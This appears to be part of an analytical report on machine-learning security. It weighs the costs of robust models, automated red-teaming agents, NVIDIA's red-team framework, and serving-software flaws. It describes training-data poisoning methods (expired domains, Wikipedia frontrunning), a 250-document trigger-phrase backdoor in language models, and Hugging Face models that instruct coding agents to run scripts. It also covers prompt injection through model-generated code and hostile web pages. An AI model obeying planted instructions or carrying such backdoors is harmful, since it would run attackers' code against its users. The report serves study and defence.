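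The two are equal when z = kpA / (1 − p + kp), and the robust model is worth using only if it loses less accuracy than this. In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate. The table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for this and other cases, excluding the cost of training.

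| Share of inputs that are attacks | An attack costs the same as a mistake | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

So the answer depends heavily on how common and how damaging attacks are. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad where nobody can recover it. They think attacks are rare in most businesses, but they based their rates for different kinds of attack largely on their own judgement.

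One reasonable judgement among these is that an attacker who already knows everything about a company's model probably has easier ways to do harm. The doubts about model theft ("wouldn't it be easier to just build their own version?") are less convincing. The copying campaigns that Google and Anthropic reported in 2026 suggest that many developers thought copying was easier.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for some high-risk uses, including in government and banking, for companies whose models end up inside other firms' products, and for antivirus software, which anyone can buy and take apart. They also value the research for what it teaches about how models learn, whether or not anybody attacks them. For other companies they prefer ordinary precautions, such as making users register or adding a second check. They cite a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs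 and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. A fingerprint check or registration in person might have stopped much of it.

### Whether automation changes the costs

The economic argument assumes that sophisticated attacks stay expensive, and Pearce's company now sells software meant to make them cheaper. In May 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues described an agent (a language model that can plan steps and run programs) that assembles attacks for a tester. The tester types a goal in plain English, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes a program to carry out the attack and runs it against the target. Another model scores the target's answers, and the software turns the results into a report. The tester can then ask for a different approach without starting again.

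They tried the agent on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased text. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and they report a success rate of about 85%. That rate is too high. It matches the 573 "findings" that the software recorded, but their breakdown lists only 401 full successes (59.5%) and 20 partial ones. The model refused in the other 253 cases, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. The same language model also wrote the attacks and judged the results, and they acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity.

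Even 60% in an afternoon is a lot for one person who wrote no code. The paper's title describes the time saved as "From Weeks to Hours", but Dheekonda and colleagues did not time human experts on the same task. They cite an earlier study, which Pearce co-wrote, of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to beat 30 language model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If the people who automated their attempts were also more skilled, automation explains only part of the difference.

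This weakens the argument from costs, because the agent takes over much of the engineering that the head of AI at Sophos called the expensive part. But automation also makes simple attacks cheaper, so criminals may still have no reason to prefer sophisticated ones. Some obstacles also remain. The agent made 7,727 attempts in three hours, or about 43 a minute. At Facebook, the first layer exists to stop that kind of traffic, so an attacker would have to slow down or find more accounts.

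The test measured how one model responded to requests, so it also provides little evidence about a whole deployed system. A product built on that model might filter requests and answers, limit what each account can do, or have a person check the result. The agent includes four methods for attacking older kinds of model, such as image classifiers, but the paper reports no results for those methods.

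### Why recorded attacks are scarce

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or crafted inputs. Either attackers had mostly chosen other methods, or they were attacking models and nobody noticed.

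The disagreement between Pearce and his critics depends largely on which of these is true. Pearce assumed the first when he defended Counterfit. He said that companies should act if they see more attacks, and that if they don't see more, "it's obviously not on the radar of attackers". But that conclusion holds only if the companies would notice an attack, and earlier in the same interview he had said that many machine learning systems keep no security logs.

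At the 2022 seminar, Kathrin Grosse, who has studied how companies think about the problem, summarised interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139 people, according to Biggio and colleagues. Both poisoning and evasion had happened in practice, but neither seemed frequent yet. That supports the first explanation, with a large reservation. Grosse also found that practitioners confused attacks on a model with attacks on other parts of the system, and deliberate attacks with ordinary failures, which makes their counts of attacks unreliable.

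Attackers who need thousands of queries should be easy to notice if a company monitors its queries. Eykholt and colleagues argue that this kind of probing stands out from normal use, and that simple checks can stop many attacks before they start. The 2026 reports of copying support this, since the companies that found millions of suspicious exchanges had been watching for them. If a company monitors its queries and sees nothing, attackers have probably chosen another method, but a lack of reports from a company that doesn't monitor is little evidence either way.

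Raff and colleagues suggest that a company pick some of its model's answers at random, work out carefully what each should have been, and count the mistakes. Unlike the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, a random sample includes answers that the model gave with confidence. If 5% of the answers are wrong, successful attacks can't make up much more than 5% of the inputs. But a company deciding whether to pay for a robust model may need to know whether successful attacks make up 1% of inputs or 0.01%. To find out, its reviewers would have to tell attacks from ordinary mistakes, and Apruzzese and colleagues found it extremely difficult to prove how anyone had made a deceptive page.

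## The software, data and access around the model

A company can only tell whether people are attacking its models if it knows which models it has and records what people send them. In his 2021 interview with Microsoft's podcast, Pearce said that companies often had no inventory of their models, and that their machine learning teams often logged usage and performance in ways that didn't feed into security work. On an ordinary network, a security team can scan every internal address or look up the company's list of machines. Without a similar list of models, it doesn't know what to test.

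Pearce said it was "only partly true" that the vast majority of organisations had nothing in place to protect their AI systems, as one interviewer had suggested, because "the model itself is a very small part of that whole system". Most of the rest is files on servers and websites that pass data to them. Security teams have long known how to protect those, for example through least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. Pearce thought that machine learning engineers often didn't know such practices existed. An engineer might put a model on a public website and leave a password in the code.

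This is a complaint about organisation more than technology, and the remedy is fairly cheap, since a company can extend the practices it already has to its machine learning teams. Pearce kept both sides in view a year later at LABScon, a security conference. In the abstract of Pearce's (2022) *Data Scientists Go To Jupyter*, he promised to show new ways into machine learning systems, "both traditional and algorithmic". (The title is a pun on Jupyter, a program in which data scientists write and run code in a web browser.)

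The model is clearly a small share of the components, but it could still account for much of the harm. Pearce's remark in the interview doesn't establish whether it does.

### The NVIDIA framework

In *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, a 2023 post on NVIDIA's website, Pearce and his colleague Joseph Lucas explained how their team tests machine learning systems. They define such a system broadly, to include the store of training data, the web server that runs the model and any program that acts on the model's answers.

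They divide the system's life into eight phases: planning, the six steps in Pearce's 2022 slides, which run from data collection to monitoring, and retirement. Each phase depends on the one before, so someone who breaks into one can probably affect others. Testers then assess the system in four ways.

| Assessment phase | What it covers | Who has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finding out what the system consists of and how to reach it | Conventional red teams |
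| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary flaws in software and networks | Conventional red teams |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | Machine learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Misuse, bias, and models that don't suit the place where people use them | Responsible AI teams |

All five attacks from Pearce's Black Hat slides fit into one row. NVIDIA preferred to put people with these different skills on the same or neighbouring teams.

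Pearce and Lucas also recommend security controls between the phases, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. Their example concerns the pickle, a common format for saving Python data, including many models. A pickle can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. Anyone who can alter a pickled model can therefore run a program on the machine that opens it, even without understanding the model. Pearce and Lucas would rather nobody used pickles but accept that researchers find them convenient, so they suggest allowing pickles during development and converting each model to a safer format, such as ONNX, before production.

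Other weaknesses come from tools that don't require a password. MLFlow, which tracks experiments and models, and TensorBoard, which charts a model's training, have no login by default. People often start Jupyter servers with the login turned off. Pearce and Lucas want teams to know that TensorBoard has no login and to restrict who can reach it over the network, but they don't insist that it should have one.

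In another of their examples, a programmer builds a chatbot that answers arithmetic questions by having a language model write a line of Python, which the server then runs with exec or eval. An attacker who gets the model to write a different line can run their own code on the server. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The attack requires a model that can be manipulated this way, but it is serious only because the programmer ran the model's output without checking it.

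### An altered model in a public bucket

Pearce and Lucas finish with scenarios for teams to discuss. In one, a company has left a bucket (an online storage folder) of production models open to the public, and someone has changed files in it. They ask whether a technical flaw was to blame, which machine learning processes were affected and who is responsible for the models. They also ask, "Would they know if changes have been made?"

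The cause is an ordinary mistake in the access settings. An administrator can correct it in minutes, but that doesn't repair the files. The company can find out which files changed by comparing each one's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, with an earlier record. This works only if somebody recorded each model's hash before the break-in and kept the record elsewhere, so the company needs the kind of inventory that Pearce said was missing.

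If an altered model is a pickle file, the company has to assume that every server that loaded it has run the intruder's code, and it has to investigate the rest of the network too. If the model is in a safer format, the intruder may still have changed the weights to plant a backdoor, which the usual accuracy tests would probably miss. Restoring a clean copy removes the backdoor, but if the bucket also held training data, the next model may be corrupted too. With logs of past inputs and answers, the company could find which decisions it needs to check again.

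In another scenario, the monitoring system detects someone sending a well-known dataset to a model, as Pearce did when he sent the Enron emails through Proofpoint's filter.

### How attackers can plant training data

The poisoning study that Pearce co-wrote is about how people collect data. Carlini and colleagues call the purchase of expired domains split-view poisoning, because the maintainer of an image collection and a later user see different things at the same address. For each of ten collections, they measured how much of the data was on expired domains and how much an attacker could control for $1,000.

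| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controlled for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
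| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Even the 0.01% of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought is about 40,000 pictures. To see what an attacker could do with fewer, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the researchers wanted in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought six domains from each collection and, over six months, counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

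Carlini and colleagues call their other attack, the last-minute edit to Wikipedia, frontrunning. Wikipedia makes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. Each snapshot takes nearly a day, and the software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could corrupt 6.5% of English articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They doubt that anyone would corrupt that many, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

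Neither attack requires any knowledge of the model. Both work because people train on data without checking that it matches what the maintainer saw, or that a moderator has had time to review it. Publishing a hash of each image stops split-view poisoning if the download software compares the hash with the file it receives. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. This supports Pearce's complaint that security practices exist but don't reach the people who build models.

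The hash check also rejects images that have changed in harmless ways. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized or saved again.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours. If a bad edit survives for 2.5 hours, the average they give, the chance of copying the article in that time is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Another option is to hold each snapshot back for a day while trusted moderators correct it. Neither method works for a general crawl of the web, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare against.

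The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning on CC-3M or LAION-400M. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements.

Later work suggests that an attacker needs very little text to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw the phrase. Adding 100 documents wasn't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

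Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study, while 250 documents would be 0.00016% of the data.

However, a model that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more harmful backdoor, which made a finished assistant comply with dangerous requests, but they planted it through fine-tuning data. Developers use this smaller, more carefully chosen set late in training, and it is probably harder for an outsider to reach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

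Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page got into the training data could make that page longer. If that is right, access to the data matters more than the model's sensitivity to poisoned documents, which is close to Pearce's position.

### Flaws and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found many flaws in the programs that run models, some of them the kind Pearce and Lucas had warned about. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such flaws, traced one mistake through software from several companies. The programs accepted pickles over the network without checking who had sent them, so a stranger could run code on the server. Oligo first found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, Modular's Max Server and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM in 2025. Developers had copied the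 code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Meta, NVIDIA, vLLM and Modular fixed their software, but Oligo says that SGLang's fixes were incomplete and that a piece of Microsoft research software remained vulnerable.

Another vLLM flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), had the same cause and a severity of 9.8 out of 10, but it affected only installations that used a particular add-on.

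Such discoveries continued in 2026. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and said that five were still unpatched in June. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a flaw in LMCache, another serving tool, that had no fix in October. Attackers could exploit it only if the operator had made the server reachable from other machines.

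Many operators leave their systems reachable from the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, and only 2% had a standard web login. Some of the others may have checked users in a different way.

None of this shows that anyone was attacked. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) covers another llama.cpp flaw, published in November with a severity of 9.3. The flaw was not on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used, and there were no reports of public attack code.

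Recorded attacks are fewer. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* summarises findings by Microsoft researchers about LiteLLM, a program that passes a company's requests to various AI models. Attackers used two flaws from 2026 to break into LiteLLM servers, install software to mine cryptocurrency, and steal keys to paid services. They could have done much the same on any powerful server that held valuable passwords.

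The second case involves the models more closely. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Two carried a hidden program for controlling a Windows computer remotely, and a script in the model file made every reply begin with a command to start the program. The other three told coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed "What is".

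Malspark counts more than 2,400 victims, which is probably a large overestimate. The first two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, but their uploader added the command that starts the hidden program only on 26 November, the day before the count. Copies downloaded earlier contain the program but nothing to start it. Even in later copies, the command is just text until a person or an agent runs it.

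These cases fit Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that attackers prefer cheap methods. But break-ins are also easier to recognise than attacks that cause a model to make a wrong decision. A mining program uses electricity and appears in a list of running programs, whereas a fraudulent claim that a model wrongly approves looks like any other approved claim. The recorded cases may therefore overstate the share of attacks that go through ordinary software.

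### What patching can't fix

People can mislead a model even when the server it runs on is perfectly secured. Pearce didn't break into anything when he copied Proofpoint's filter, and a model that has memorised a phone number can reveal it even on a fully patched machine. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that programmers can often fix ordinary software flaws with small changes to the code, but many well-known weaknesses in models have no known fix. They don't think this is unique to AI, because Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors, also has no general fix. Companies manage Spectre by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of defence.

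NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in 2025 after Pearce had left the company, takes the argument about layers further. A CVE number is meant to identify a particular weakness that somebody can fix. NVIDIA argues that extraction, evasion and leaks of training data don't qualify, because they affect machine learning models in general and happen while the model works as designed. It places the fault in applications that allow unlimited queries or return too much detail. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through a badly written website. The fix belongs in the website, because the database is working as designed.

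NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned. The poisoned file has a specific defect that other copies of the same design don't have, so a CVE might help users find and replace it.

This is sensible advice about record-keeping. Users couldn't act on a CVE for the fact that an image classifier can be fooled. The Proofpoint entry also fits the rule, since it names the product that exposed the scores. But NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection makes the remaining problem look easier than it is. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but there is no equally reliable way to make a language model ignore instructions in the text it reads. NVIDIA says the application should detect or limit hostile queries, but its developers may not have a way to do this, because a query designed to fool a model can look ordinary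 to the application too.

Sinha and colleagues propose that conventional and AI red teams join forces, since attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. They cite a review of 168 papers on red teaming. None of the 69 about conventional teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 about AI teams described scanning a system or exploiting ordinary software. The split is striking, though papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on flaws in models and neglect how models interact with users and their surroundings.

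Some people want to keep the fields apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They worry that the habits of conventional security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that a system with insecure parts can still be secure if it has the right controls. The second point is the best general defence of Pearce's position, because it means a company may not need to repair the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* therefore recommends designs that don't depend on the model being secure.

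### When models can act

The disagreement is about which layer causes most of the harm, and nobody has good figures. The harm from the LiteLLM break-ins belongs to the software layer. The copying campaigns of 2026 are harder to classify. The copiers learned from the model's ordinary answers, so they didn't need a flaw in anyone's server, but many of them got those answers through fraudulent accounts, which is a failure to control access.

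The layers may also be getting harder to separate. In 2023 the danger of running a model's output as code came from what Pearce and Lucas considered clumsy programming, but developers now build coding agents to run such code on purpose. Half of the 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026 listed on the *AI Red Team* page of NVIDIA, where Pearce's former team works, have "agent" or "agentic" in the title. The three Hugging Face models aimed at coding agents show how an attack can depend on several layers, since the attacker needed a website that would host the files, a model that would pass on the instructions and an agent with permission to run commands.

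If an agent reads a hostile web page and deletes a company's files, an investigator could blame the model for following the page's instructions or the administrator who let the agent delete files. Least privilege helps because an agent can't be tricked into deleting files it has no permission to delete. But an agent that handles someone's email must be able to read and send messages, so an attacker who misleads it can steal those messages without any further access.
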